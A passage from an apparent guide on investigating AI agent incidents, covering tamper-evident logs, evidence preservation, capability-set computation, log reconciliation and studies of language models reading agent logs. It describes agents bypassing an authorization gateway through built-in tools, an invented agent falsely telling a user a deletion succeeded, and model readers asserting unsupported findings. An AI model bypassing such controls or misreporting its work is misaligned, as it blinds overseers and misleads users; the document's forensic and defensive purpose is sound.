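*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The design also eases the conflict between privacy and evidence. Each link in the chain covers the decision and a hash of the content, while the content is stored separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the gateway erases the content, keeps the rest of the row, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, so an investigator can prove that the gateway allowed a particular call but can no longer read the full text. If a copy of the text turns up elsewhere, such as in a recipient's mailbox,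 the investigator could check it against the stored hash.

In Kodathala's design, the gateway holds the secret keys that authenticate users' messages, so it could produce valid authentication codes for messages that nobody sent. Kodathala acknowledges that the record is therefore convincing to the company that runs the gateway but not to an outside adjudicator who distrusts that company.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder designed for disputes of that kind. It combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and periodically publishes a 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, where neither party to a dispute can change it. In a test that tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, the hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the change to the last event each time. With Merkle trees added,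 the recorder caught all ten of each. Only the published hashes exposed a fork, in which the log's owner keeps two internally consistent histories and shows different ones to different people.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing hashes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At one event per second, batches of that size leave the most recent 100 seconds or so unprotected. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal investigations. The blockchain is worth its extra complexity only when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust.

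All four papers report short delays, but they timed different things:

| Source | Time per action | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nian and colleagues | 8.3 ms (median) | The whole check before a tool call, including a network round trip |
| Muruaga | 0.05 ms (median), 0.24 ms (99th percentile) | The authorisation check on an idle machine, without the time to write to the evidence store |
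| Kodathala | At most 0.03 ms | The policy decision and two database writes |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 ms (median) | Recording one event, without the time to reach the blockchain |

Muruaga's figure excludes the slow part of the step that the guarantee depends on. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds about 0.03 ms. Its abstract gives the added time as 0.048 ms, but the detailed results show that this is the total, compared with 0.020 ms for an ordinary log. All of these figures come from developers testing their own software. Still, even the slowest result is tiny compared with the 1.1 to 12.5 seconds that the models took to respond in Kodathala's tests, so speed is a weak reason for a company to leave its agents' logs unprotected.

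### Claims that a log is complete

Muruaga describes the audit trail in *Bounded Agents* as complete, meaning that there is evidence of every executed action. This follows from the design if the gateway is the only route to the tools, but the guarantee doesn't cover actions that take another route.

Kodathala's tests show how easily that can happen. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on beside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway. An investigator who checked only the gateway's log would have found an unbroken chain and no record of the action.

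Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can check the agent's configuration for overlapping tools. The company can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or it can keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to use. An investigator can likewise ask which tools were enabled on the day of the incident, where the machine could connect, and what credentials were on it. If the agent could have bypassed the gateway, a lack of entries in the gateway's log is poor evidence that it did nothing.

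Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, and that nobody can tell from the log whether an event was withheld from within a batch. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that lets outsiders verify which software it is running, which would make the gateway harder, though not impossible, to bypass.

Gaps also affect how an auditor reads a sequence that looks complete. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Marking the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved.

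Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping a log. Nian and colleagues also report on a method that embeds statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests, but agent-level accuracy was only 21% to 24% once the testers had removed all agent identifiers. The method works only if the company embedded the signals in advance, and it cannot repair an altered record.

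An incomplete log can still prove a violation. Zhao points out that one authenticated email that broke a policy refutes the claim that every email complied, even if other records are missing. Confirming the claim is much harder because it requires evidence that the records captured every email.

### Comparing independent records

Investigators should check any important action against at least two records that different parties wrote and that no single party could have changed. In Zhao's worked example, which uses invented data, a firm's agent emails documents to outside addresses. The agent writes one log, the server that grants permissions writes another, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes a third. For one email, the agent's log includes a permission. The server's log shows that a person approved that permission at 10:02:11 for the same recipient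 and attachment, and the gateway's log shows the delivery four seconds later. The gateway calculated the attachment's hash itself, and the result matches the hash in the other two logs.

If the gateway had copied a hash supplied by the agent, the match would have shown only that the gateway had copied it correctly. Investigators should check where each matching field came from before counting it as independent confirmation.

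For another email in the example, the agent's log lacks the identifier that links the three records, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether this email complied, and the audit should name the missing record. It would be a mistake to report the email as compliant because no evidence contradicts it.

Investigators have to check the transcript and the mail server's log for entries that appear in only one of them. If the server delivered a message that isn't in the transcript, the transcript may have lost an entry, or another program may have used the same account. If the transcript contains a call that the server never received, the harness may have discarded the call, the connection may have failed, or the entry may be false.

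*Hearsay* describes an automated version of this check. A process outside the harness's control logs every request to the model and every reply, and a program compares this log with the harness's own record. Text that appears only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record. Text that appears only in the harness's record was fabricated or rewritten, unless it is one of a short list of messages that a harness legitimately writes itself. The comparison is automated because people who had the outside log to read answered no better than people without it. The comparison doesn't show whether a proposed email was sent, so that still has to be checked in the mail server's log.

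A company that has switched on Bedrock's invocation logging already has something similar, because AWS writes that log rather than the harness. But AWS delivers the log to storage in the customer's own account. The log and the transcript are less independent than they look if the agent's execution identity could delete files there, or if one administrator controls both.

### Preserving the evidence

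People who discover a misbehaving agent tend to switch it off, which can destroy evidence. The machine loses its working memory, a temporary container may disappear along with its files, and restarting OpenClaw can delete its older runtime logs. It is usually better to leave the machine running and first cut the agent off from other systems, by suspending its execution identity or blocking its network connection. The investigator should record exactly when this was done, because later permission errors will come from the suspension and not from new attempts by the agent to exceed its authority. If the agent is still destroying data and cannot be isolated quickly, stopping the damage has to take priority over preserving evidence.

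The next step is to take a snapshot, a copy of the machine's state at one moment. Many cloud snapshots contain only the disk, so an investigator who wants the working memory has to capture it separately or save the whole virtual machine while it is paused. The copy should include the agent's logs, settings, instruction files and memory notes. The investigator also needs to pause any automatic deletion and export records held by other services before they expire.

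Investigators should take the snapshot before questioning the agent, because new messages add to the transcript and may lead the agent to rewrite its memory notes or the harness to summarise earlier conversation. To get the agent's explanation, they can restore a copy on an isolated machine without working credentials and question it there.

The investigator should hash each copy as soon as it exists, work on a second copy, and leave the first untouched. The hashes must be kept away from the copies, just as a log's latest hash belongs outside the log, because someone who can reach both could replace both. A matching hash later shows that the copy hasn't changed since collection, but not whether the log was changed before then. Hashing a snapshot is better than hashing a live file, because a harness that is still running may add a line and change the hash even though nobody has tampered with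 the file.

A chain of custody is the written history of a piece of evidence. It records who collected the item, when, from which system and with what tool, the item's hash, and everyone who has held it or had access to it since. For a cloud log export, it should also include the account, region, time range and exact search. Without the search terms, a later reader cannot tell whether a call missing from the export never happened or was filtered out.

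## Working out which functions the agent could invoke

After preserving the evidence, the investigator can work out what the agent could do, starting with the list of tools that the harness sent to the model. This list can overstate or understate the agent's capabilities. It may include a tool that would have failed every time because the execution identity lacked the permission. It may also include a one-line description of a shell or code interpreter through which the agent could take thousands of unlisted actions.

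Asking the agent which tools it has is also unreliable. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation of generative AI autonomous agents* reproduces default instructions for Bedrock's managed agents, which tell the model never to reveal its tools and to reply that it cannot answer. Even without such an instruction, a model may leave out a tool or list one that doesn't exist. The investigator therefore has to use settings, permissions and network rules to work out the capability set, meaning everything the agent could have done at a given moment.

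### Four layers

What an agent could do depends on the tools described to the model, the tools the harness would run, the permissions of the identity it ran under, and the systems it could reach over the network.

A model normally calls only the tools whose descriptions it has received. But a description may not match the code, so a tool called `archive_mail` might delete messages. Many harnesses get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets separate programs, called servers, offer tools to a harness. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires harnesses to treat a server's notes on how a tool behaves as untrusted unless they trust the server. An investigator should read the code of each important tool, in the version that ran.

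The harness controls which calls run. It can block calls to listed tools, and if carelessly written, it can also run unlisted ones. For example, if it looks up whatever name the model returns among all loaded functions, an email that names a hidden function could be enough to get that function called. Actions that need a person's approval still belong in the capability set, marked "with approval", because people sometimes approve things by mistake.

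The permissions of the execution identity may be spread over several accounts. A managed agent on Bedrock has a service role, and its tools are often functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code, each with its own role. The agent's role and the function's access policy determine whether the agent can call the function, while the function's role determines what the function can do to a database. An investigator who reads only the agent's role might wrongly conclude that the agent could not touch the database. MCP servers need the same check. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that these servers frequently run with broad access to their host machines.

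An agent cannot use a permission if its software cannot connect to the relevant system. According to AWS, a Lambda function can reach the public internet by default, but one attached to a customer's private network can reach only what is available there. Network access can also add to the functions an agent can invoke, because some internal systems require no password from anyone who can connect to them.

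These layers affect a narrow tool and a code interpreter very differently:

| Layer | `send_email` | `run_code` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Takes a recipient and a body | Takes any program the model can write |
| Harness | Asks the user before each message | Runs the program at once |
| Identity | May send from one address | May do whatever its cloud role allows |
| Network | Connects to the mail service | Connects to anything the machine can reach |

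Every layer restricts `send_email`, but the description and the harness barely restrict `run_code`. The agent can therefore use `run_code` to do whatever the identity and the network allow.

### An algorithm for the capability set

Credentials complicate the count, because one credential often gives access to another. A role that can read a password store, for instance, indirectly confers whatever those passwords unlock. The investigator can follow such chains with a simple procedure:

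1. List the agent's tools and the credentials those tools can use.
2. For each credential, add every action it permits that some tool can carry out over the available network.
3. Search everything those actions let the agent read for further passwords, keys and tokens, and add them to the list of credentials.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round turns up no new credential.

In symbols, let C_n be the set of credentials after n rounds, A(C) the actions the agent can carry out with the credentials in C, and R(A) the credentials that those actions let it read. Each round then computes

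`C_(n+1) = C_n ∪ R(A(C_n))`

The procedure stops when a round adds no new credentials, so that C_(n+1) equals C_n. The capability set is then A(C_n). The procedure always stops because each earlier round adds at least one credential and a company has a finite number of them.

Take an invented office assistant with three mail tools (search, read and send) and one code tool. The code tool runs on a cloud server under a role that needs to read one folder of meeting notes. To save time, an administrator has given the role full access to stored files and permission to read the company's password store. The mail tools use a token on another machine, which the code tool cannot reach. Counting each kind of operation as one action, the rounds go like this:

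| Round | Actions added | Total actions | Credentials found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Search, read and send mail; run code | 4 | The cloud role |
| 1 | List, read, overwrite and delete stored files; list and read stored passwords | 10 | A mail administrator's key and a database password |
| 2 | Read any mailbox, delete any email, add a forwarding rule; read, change and delete customer records | 16 | A payment service token, left in the customer database |
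| 3 | None, because a firewall blocks the payment service | 16 | None |

The model's tool list had four entries, but the assistant could take sixteen kinds of action. With a role that could read only the meeting notes, it could have taken five. Without the code tool, it could have taken three, however broad the role, because no mail tool can use the role. Either removing the code tool or narrowing the role would have prevented most of the exposure.

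An approval step on `send_email` would not have helped much here. With the mail administrator's key, the assistant's code could add a rule that forwards every incoming message to an outside address without calling `send_email`.

The firewall keeps two actions, viewing payments and issuing refunds, out of the total. But the assistant could still email the payment token to someone outside the firewall, so the company should treat the token as exposed. The firewall would also be less useful if the role could start new servers elsewhere in the cloud, so the procedure should treat a new place to run code like a new credential.

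The totals are useful for comparing configurations, but they don't measure severity, because deleting all the customer records and searching the inbox each count as one action.

In a real system, the first round can turn up several credentials. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its Telegram token in its main settings file and its model providers' keys in another file nearby. An agent with an unrestricted shell under the same user account can read both. A password that a colleague once emailed to the inbox is also a credential if any tool can use it.

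The result includes actions that the model would probably never have tried, so "could" does not mean "was likely to". It also omits anything the agent could do by exploiting a software flaw, because permission records do not list those actions. An investigator who suspects such an attack has to check the affected systems for known vulnerabilities separately.

### Scheduled jobs and sub-agents

An agent that can schedule jobs can act later, with whatever permissions apply then. Suppose the assistant creates a nightly clean-up job on Monday, when its role cannot delete anything, and the job fails three times. On Thursday an administrator, for an unrelated reason, gives the role permission to delete files. That night the job deletes some, although nobody has given the assistant an instruction since Monday. To catch this, the investigator has to list the jobs that existed at the time of the incident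 and run the procedure with Thursday's permissions.

If the agent can edit a script that another account runs, it can add commands that run with that account's permissions, even without the account's password. Those permissions therefore belong in the capability set.

Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have credentials of their own. If the main agent can start a sub-agent and give it a task, the sub-agent's tools and credentials should be included in step 1. In a well-designed system, each delegation passes on less authority than the delegating agent had, but the investigator should check this instead of assuming it. Agents that share a credential need extra care, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed, because each agent's capability set must include that credential's permissions.

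### The capability set at the time of the incident

After an incident, people tend to remove the tool or narrow the role that seems to have caused it. An investigator who examines the system a week later may then find that the agent's current tools and permissions would not allow what it did.

For OpenClaw's settings, Gruber and Hilgert's method is to take the most recent dated copy from before the incident. If the incident happened at 15:20 on 14 May and there are copies from 2 May, from 09:10 on 14 May and from 18:40 on 14 May, the investigator would use the 09:10 copy. Comparing it with the 18:40 copy shows what somebody changed afterwards, such as a tool that was removed. The chosen copy only approximates the settings in force during the incident, because a program may run on old settings until it restarts, and an edit made by hand may not update the date inside the file.

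The invocation log, if there is one, is the best source for the tool descriptions. Otherwise, comparing the tool lists of successive runs in OpenClaw's runtime log can show when a tool appeared or vanished. The entries Gruber and Hilgert found were in the format for Google's models, and other providers' formats can differ, so a search for one format might miss entries in another. OpenClaw's session index may also hold a snapshot of the agent's skills, which are instruction files on how to use its tools. A skill grants no permission, but it may be where the model got an unusual command.

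For a cloud role, the investigator can start from today's permissions and work backwards, undoing each later change. CloudTrail's default history should contain recent changes, under names such as `AttachRolePolicy` and `DetachRolePolicy`. If somebody attached a full-access policy in March and detached it on 15 May, the role had full access on 14 May. A policy's text can change while the policy stays attached, so the investigator also needs to look for new versions of each policy.

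Investigators also need the firewall rules, the code behind each tool and the contents of the password store as they stood on that date. Few systems record all of this in one place, and Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw doesn't explicitly log which capabilities were available. Investigators should therefore state which parts of the finding come from a dated record and which are inferences.

### Tool lists under the Model Context Protocol

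MCP makes it harder to establish which tools the agent had at the time, because the tool list can change while a session is running. Under the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, the harness sends a `tools/list` request and the server must return the tools currently available to that caller. The list may also depend on the credentials sent with the request, so that callers see only the tools their permissions cover. An investigator who queries the server with an administrator's token may therefore see tools that the server never offered to the agent.

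However, the tool list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. If two sessions used the same server and credentials at the same time, and the server follows the rules, a list recovered from one session is good evidence of the other's list. The evidence is weaker for servers on an older revision of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) rules for tool lists, from November 2025, did not include this restriction, and according to the Model Context Protocol proposal to remove sessions, some servers tied their lists to a session.

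Every request in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol includes the protocol revision, so investigators can identify it from a captured request. They will need to check the revision more often now that the protocol's maintainers have moved to a six-month release cycle.

The harness may also be using an old copy of the list. Servers must now state how long a harness can treat each list as fresh, a feature McCaffrey (2026) proposed in *TTL for List Results*, where the example period is five minutes. A server may change its tools before the period ends, and a harness that cannot fetch a new list may keep using the expired one. The harness might therefore show the model a tool that the server has removed, or leave out one that the server has added. Long lists arrive in pages that expire separately, so a harness's list can combine tools from two different times.

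A server can send a notice when its tools change, but a missing notice is weak evidence that the tools stayed the same. The Model Context Protocol (2026) rules on subscriptions forbid servers from sending any type of notice that the harness has not requested. A missing request for the tool list is also weak evidence that a sub-agent never had the list. A harness can fetch the list once and let every sub-agent reuse it, so the server's log may contain one request for a dozen sub-agents.

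According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the July revision requires calls sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A company's network gateway may therefore have logged which tools an agent called even if it didn't keep the messages. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so an entry for `search` is of little use without the server's address.

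### Could, tried and failed, or did

For each important action, a report should distinguish between whether the agent could have done it, tried and failed, or did it. Settings, permissions and network rules support the finding that the agent could have done it. To establish a failed attempt, investigators need a record of the call and its error. To establish a completed action, they need evidence from the system that changed.

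Suppose the cloud logs show that the office assistant's role listed the names of the stored passwords but never read any of them. The assistant could have opened every mailbox in the company, but there is no evidence that it took the first step of reading the key. The company should still narrow the role, but it would be wrong to tell employees that the assistant had read their mail.

A failed call does not always show that the agent lacked the capability. MCP separates protocol errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, from execution errors, which occur when a tool exists but fails. An unknown-tool error suggests that the server offered no tool of that name to that caller. An execution error may mean that a service refused permission, or that the model wrote a date in the wrong format and could succeed on the next attempt. A timeout is harder to interpret because the server may have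 finished the action after the harness stopped waiting, and only the receiving system's log can show whether it did.

The investigator can also check the capability set against completed actions. If the payment service shows a refund made with the token from the customer database, either the set of sixteen actions is incomplete or another program used the token. The investigator should then look for a gap in the firewall, a missed tool, or someone else with access to the database.

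### Policy simulators

Cloud permissions are hard to work out by reading the policies, because several can apply to one request. The simulator described in AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* takes an action and a resource and returns "allowed" or "denied". When a policy explicitly allows or denies the action, the simulator also identifies that policy. It sends no real requests to any service, so an investigator can test hundreds of actions against a role without changing anything.

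The simulator can easily give a result for the wrong date. In AWS, `SimulatePrincipalPolicy` tests the policies attached to a role now, and another operation tests policy text that the investigator supplies. The second is the right one for a past incident. Some policies apply only under certain conditions, such as a particular network address, and the investigator has to enter those values as they were at the time. The simulator also accepts resources that don't exist, so a result of "allowed" doesn't prove that there was a file to delete.

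Agents on AWS usually run under roles, and AWS's policy simulator does not support resource-based policies for roles. These policies are attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and determine who may use it. The simulator may therefore return "allowed" for a request that the bucket's policy would have blocked, or "denied" for one that it would have permitted. The investigator has to read these policies separately.

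AWS's *How do I use the IAM policy simulator* says that the simulator cannot simulate access from one AWS account to another or test organisation-wide policies that contain conditions. However, AWS's technical documentation says that the simulator does evaluate those conditions, so a result that depends on such a policy needs confirmation from another source. AWS also warns that simulated results can differ from those in the live environment.

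Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that retrieves the access attempts of the past 90 days, replays them under the current policy and a proposed one, and reports the differences. This helps predict whether a new restriction will interrupt anyone's work, but it doesn't show everything an agent could have done. If an agent had permission to delete a database and never tried to, there is no attempt to replay, so the permission won't appear in the comparison.

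### Test calls

Policy simulators do not test the harness, the code behind a tool or the network. The investigator may have to make a test call to find out whether the harness would have run a hidden function, or whether the firewall blocked the payment service.

Test calls are best made on a copy of the system. On the live system, testing `send_email` might send an email, and even a harmless read adds log entries under the agent's identity, which someone could later mistake for the agent's own activity. The live system's permissions may also have been tightened since the incident, so a refused call wouldn't show that the agent lacked access at the time.

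The investigator can build the copy from the snapshot, with test credentials in place of the real ones, and restore the settings, tool code and permissions from the day of the incident. Sending calls straight to the harness is better than prompting the model, which may choose a different tool each time. If a call fails on the copy, the investigator still has to find out whether a limit that applied on the day of the incident stopped it or the copy is missing something, such as a server that nobody restored.

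## Rebuilding the sequence of actions

To get from what an agent could have done to what it did, an investigator has to combine records that different programs wrote on different machines. The work has four steps:

1. Convert every timestamp to one clock.
2. Pair each tool call with its result by the identifier they share.
3. Match each pair to an entry in the log of the system that received the call.
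4. List every call and log entry that has no match.

### Six log lines

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email some notes to Priya and delete an old thread. The investigator has this invented excerpt from two logs:

| Line | Log | Time | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Transcript | 14:02:10 | Calls `c1` (`send_email`, notes to Priya) and `c2` (`delete_thread`, thread 55) |
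| 2 | Transcript | 14:02:11 | Result for `c2`: error, permission denied |
| 3 | Transcript | 14:02:13 | Result for `c1`: accepted, message `m-81` |
| 4 | Transcript | 14:02:16 | Text to the employee: notes sent, thread deleted |
| 5 | Mail server | 14:03:42 | Accepted message `m-81`, to Priya |
| 6 | Mail server | 14:03:50 | Accepted message `m-82`, to an address outside the company |

Both logs use UTC, and both messages came from the assistant's account. The mail server logs accepted messages and deletions but not refused requests.

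By these timestamps, the server accepted `m-81` 89 seconds after the harness received the acceptance, which is impossible, so the clocks must disagree. The message identifier ties lines 3 and 5 together without relying on the time, so the investigator can use them to measure the difference. The server must have accepted the message after the harness made the call and before it recorded the result. If the server's clock is ahead of the harness's by d, then

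`t_server − t_result ≤ d ≤ t_server − t_call`

Here d is between 89 and 92 seconds, so the message to the outside address went out between 14:02:18 and 14:02:21 on the harness's clock, two to five seconds after the assistant's closing text. The logs record whole seconds, which could widen these ranges slightly but doesn't change the order. Without the correction, the gap would have looked like a minute and a half, and an investigator might have dismissed the message as unrelated.

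Each further matched pair gives another range for d. If the ranges don't overlap, either the difference between the clocks changed during the period or one of the matches is wrong. Investigators should also check which time zone each log uses and whether it records the start or the end of an operation.

The results in lines 2 and 3 came back in the opposite order to the calls. An investigator who paired them by position instead of by call identifier would wrongly conclude that the email failed and the deletion succeeded. In OpenClaw's runtime log, Gruber and Hilgert also found a run identifier beside each call identifier, which helps to group the calls from one interaction with the user.

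The best key for the third step is an identifier that the receiving system issued, such as `m-81`. Without one, the investigator has to compare the account, recipient, content and corrected time, and should describe the match as only probable if another call would fit equally well. Matches are not always one to one. An email to three people may produce three delivery entries, and a software library that resends a request after a timeout may send two emails for one tool call.

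In the excerpt, `c1` matches line 5. Line 4 lists the deletion as done, but the mail server has no entry for it. Line 6 has no tool call.

### Reading the mismatches

**A call with no effect.** The error in line 2 explains why `c2` left no trace at the server, and the investigator can confirm this by checking that thread 55 is still in the mailbox. A call that returned success but left no trace is harder to explain. The tool may have queued the request and returned before anything happened, or it may have been running in test mode. If a call has no result, the runtime log can help. A start entry but no end entry suggests that something interrupted the call, though the action may still have gone through. If there is no start entry, the harness may have been holding the call for approval.

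**An effect with no call.** Line 6 could have come from another session of the same agent, a forwarding rule on the mail server, or another program using the account. It could also have come from a script run through a code tool. A script that sends fifty emails appears in the transcript as one call, so the investigator should check whether any code was running between 14:02:18 and 14:02:21. The investigator should also check the runtime log for a call missing from the transcript.

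Five seconds after the harness recorded an error for the delete call, the assistant told the employee that it had deleted the thread. This false report deserves its own finding because the employee may have acted on it, perhaps by assuring a supplier that the company no longer held its data. She may never have seen the error, since some harnesses show users only the closing text. The records don't show why the model made the claim, so it is safer to call the claim "false" than to say the model "lied".

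After a timeout, the transcript may show that a call failed when the server's records show that it succeeded. The agent may then try again and send the same email twice.

### Scheduled jobs, sub-agents and other companies

To explain line 6, the investigator has to look beyond the session the employee was typing in. In OpenClaw, the call that starts a sub-agent records the task and the new session's identifier. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the session index may also name the parent session in its `spawnedBy` field.

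Suppose the investigator finds a sub-agent that the assistant started at 14:01 to summarise a supplier's thread. Its transcript contains a call `c9` to `send_email` and the result `m-82`, so line 6 now has a match. The investigator can trace the message back to `c9`, then to the sub-agent's session, the call that started that session, and the employee's request for a summary.

A scheduled job leaves a longer gap between the request and the action. OpenClaw keeps a history of each job's run times and outcomes. The job may run inside the main session, where it appears as a system event, or in a session with its own transcript. Besides this history, the investigator needs the call that created or last changed the job. That call may be weeks older than the incident, and its logs may have expired.

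The chain is hardest to follow when it leaves the company. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service may trust the platform that sent a request without identifying the person the platform was acting for. Each organisation can verify its own part of the chain, but none holds all the records. The investigator should note the request identifier, exact time and account for each call to another company, and ask that company to preserve the matching log entries. If the two companies share no identifier, the other company can search only by account and time, and a busy platform may have sent it hundreds of requests in the same minute.

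### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for calls that pass authentication but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because the calls look legitimate. Line 6 would be an example if the sub-agent's transcript had disappeared. The mail server would show a valid account and an accepted message, but nothing would connect the message to an employee's request.

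In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the software company Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The other 72% may be able to do so in some environments, so the figure doesn't show what share of actions is untraceable. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that related failures can arise without an attacker whenever agents delegate work to one another.

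Even with better analysis, ordinary logs may not show which of an agent's actions belonged to the same task. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to Slack and writes a report. Each event has its own trace, the identifier that monitoring software gives to a chain of linked operations. The log is consistent with one task, two tasks or five, depending on whether the events are grouped by time, tool or trace.

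The paper proves that if a log doesn't record which delegation each event belongs to, an investigator can divide the events between two delegations in several ways that would all produce the same log. The paper's six-event example fails to illustrate this because the two groupings it compares are the same, but the proof doesn't depend on the example. The result applies only to logs of who did what, when and with what outcome. An investigator who also has transcripts can often tell from the text which request led to which call.

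Adding a session identifier to every event helps less than one might expect. One delegation can produce several sessions when an agent retries its work, and a sub-agent in another program has a session of its own. A session identifier also doesn't record which delegation gave rise to which. To close the gap, these items have to travel with each request:

- an identifier for the delegation
- the identifier of the parent delegation, if an agent passed on part of its task
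- the authenticated person or service that gave the authority
- the agent, and the particular instance of it that acted
- the identifier of the tool call

The list follows Mishra and Sharad's scheme but adds the tool call's identifier, which the matching procedure needs. In their design, a gateway between the agent and its tools issues the delegation identifiers and links them to authenticated users. If agents could write their own identifiers, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation. The gateway also marks an event "unknown" when the delegation is missing, because a blank field might just mean lost data.

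These identifiers are useful only if the receiving system logs them. A company that doesn't want to reveal its employees' names to a supplier could send a code that only the company can look up.

Mishra and Sharad tested the problem on simulated workloads. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when they retried often. It recovered all of them in a workload with several agents, where each delegation happened to produce one connected trace. Their own scheme recovers every event that passes through the gateway, but this follows from the design, not from the experiment. In a small deployment, it added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 ms to 95% of calls. Both researchers work at Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis business, so they have a commercial interest in richer logs.

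A delegation identifier also doesn't show that the person wanted the action. The message in line 6 would carry the employee's delegation identifier, even though she asked only for a summary.

### A correct answer and a supported one

A busy agent can produce thousands of log lines, so investigators may want a language model to read them. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested how far investigators can rely on the model's answers. They used saved runs from the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents' tasks and prompt-injection attacks.

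In these runs, three smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted as the agent. They were instructed to explain each action before calling a tool and to cite their inputs by labels such as `in-3`. A separate table linked each label to a saved record. The researchers selected 96 runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. Sixty-four of these had a suitable action, and the researchers used a fixed rule to pick one action and one value, such as a recipient's account number, from each.

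Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the evidence and answered three questions about each value:

1. Did it appear in the user's request?
2. Which earlier records contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, the agent opened a bill that contained an account number, then sent money to that account and cited `in-3`. Without the table, a reader can see that the bill contains the number but not that `in-3` refers to the bill, so the justified answer to the third question is that the evidence is insufficient. Sonnet correctly named the bill both with and without the table, but the evidence supported its answer only when it had the table.

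The researchers scored the two properties separately. Of the 64 cases, 28 needed the table to settle the third question:

| Reader | Label table | Justified "insufficient evidence" | Supported finding | Unsupported assertion | Unsupported but matching the full record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
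| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Luna's remaining two answers with the table were wrong but asserted nothing unsupported.

Sonnet found every record that contained the value in all 64 cases, so poor reading does not explain its 26 unsupported assertions in the same condition. In those 26, it filled in the missing link with a plausible guess, and 22 of the guesses were right. An investigator who spot-checked those answers against the full record would have trusted the method too much.

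An ordinary accuracy score would hide most of the problem. Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that the visible evidence justified from 26 to 49. Luna's matching answers rose from 43 to 49, and its justified answers rose from 38 to 49.

Both readers remained unreliable when given the table. Each gave 15 unjustified answers out of 64, including unnecessary abstentions, missing records and extra records. In the 36 cases that didn't need the table, supplying it reduced Luna's justified answers from 31 to 28 and increased Sonnet's from 24 to 25. The researchers also replaced the labels with random strings, in case names like `in-3` led the readers to guess. Without the table, the random labels reduced Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

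Asking a second model is a weak check on the first model's answer. Without the table, the two readers gave the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 of the 64 cases. An investigator might have taken their agreement as confirmation, although neither had seen the evidence for the answer.

An earlier experiment on the same cases found that the agent's own explanation could make readers less accurate. With only the tool log, Luna and Sonnet both correctly declined in all 64 cases to say which record the agent had cited. When they were also given the explanation, but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. Their scores for finding the value also fell, Luna's from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

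Yun and colleagues also wrote a rule-based program that searched the records for the exact value and looked up the labels. It gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, both with and without the table. Without the table, it reached a definite finding in 36 cases and abstained in 28. With the table, it reached a definite finding in all 64, but only 24 of those findings named a source. In 22 cases no record qualified, and in 18 the agent had left out its citations. The perfect score is unsurprising because the program applied the same rules that defined a justified answer, but it does show that these particular questions can be answered without a language model.

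The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the table deliberately, so the results don't show how often real logs lack such links. They ran both readers without extended reasoning and collected one answer per condition. A newer model, or the same models with reasoning on, might do better. They chose Sonnet after seeing Luna's results, and no human investigators took part. Even a supported answer to the third question shows only what the agent cited, which may not be what led it to act.

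### Logs with missing pieces

Exact matching fails when an identifier or log entry is missing, and a model may then be more useful. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that traces security alerts back to the attacker's point of entry. The system reads logs of processes, files and network connections on ordinary computers, not agents' transcripts, but those logs have similar gaps.

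SherAgent alternates between searching and filtering. A language model fills in prepared database queries, keeps up to three promising results, and adds them to a tree that records the investigation's progress. If a query finds nothing useful, the system widens it, for example by dropping a file's extension or searching the parent folder. When it joins two events that no log entry connects, it labels the link a "potential correlation".

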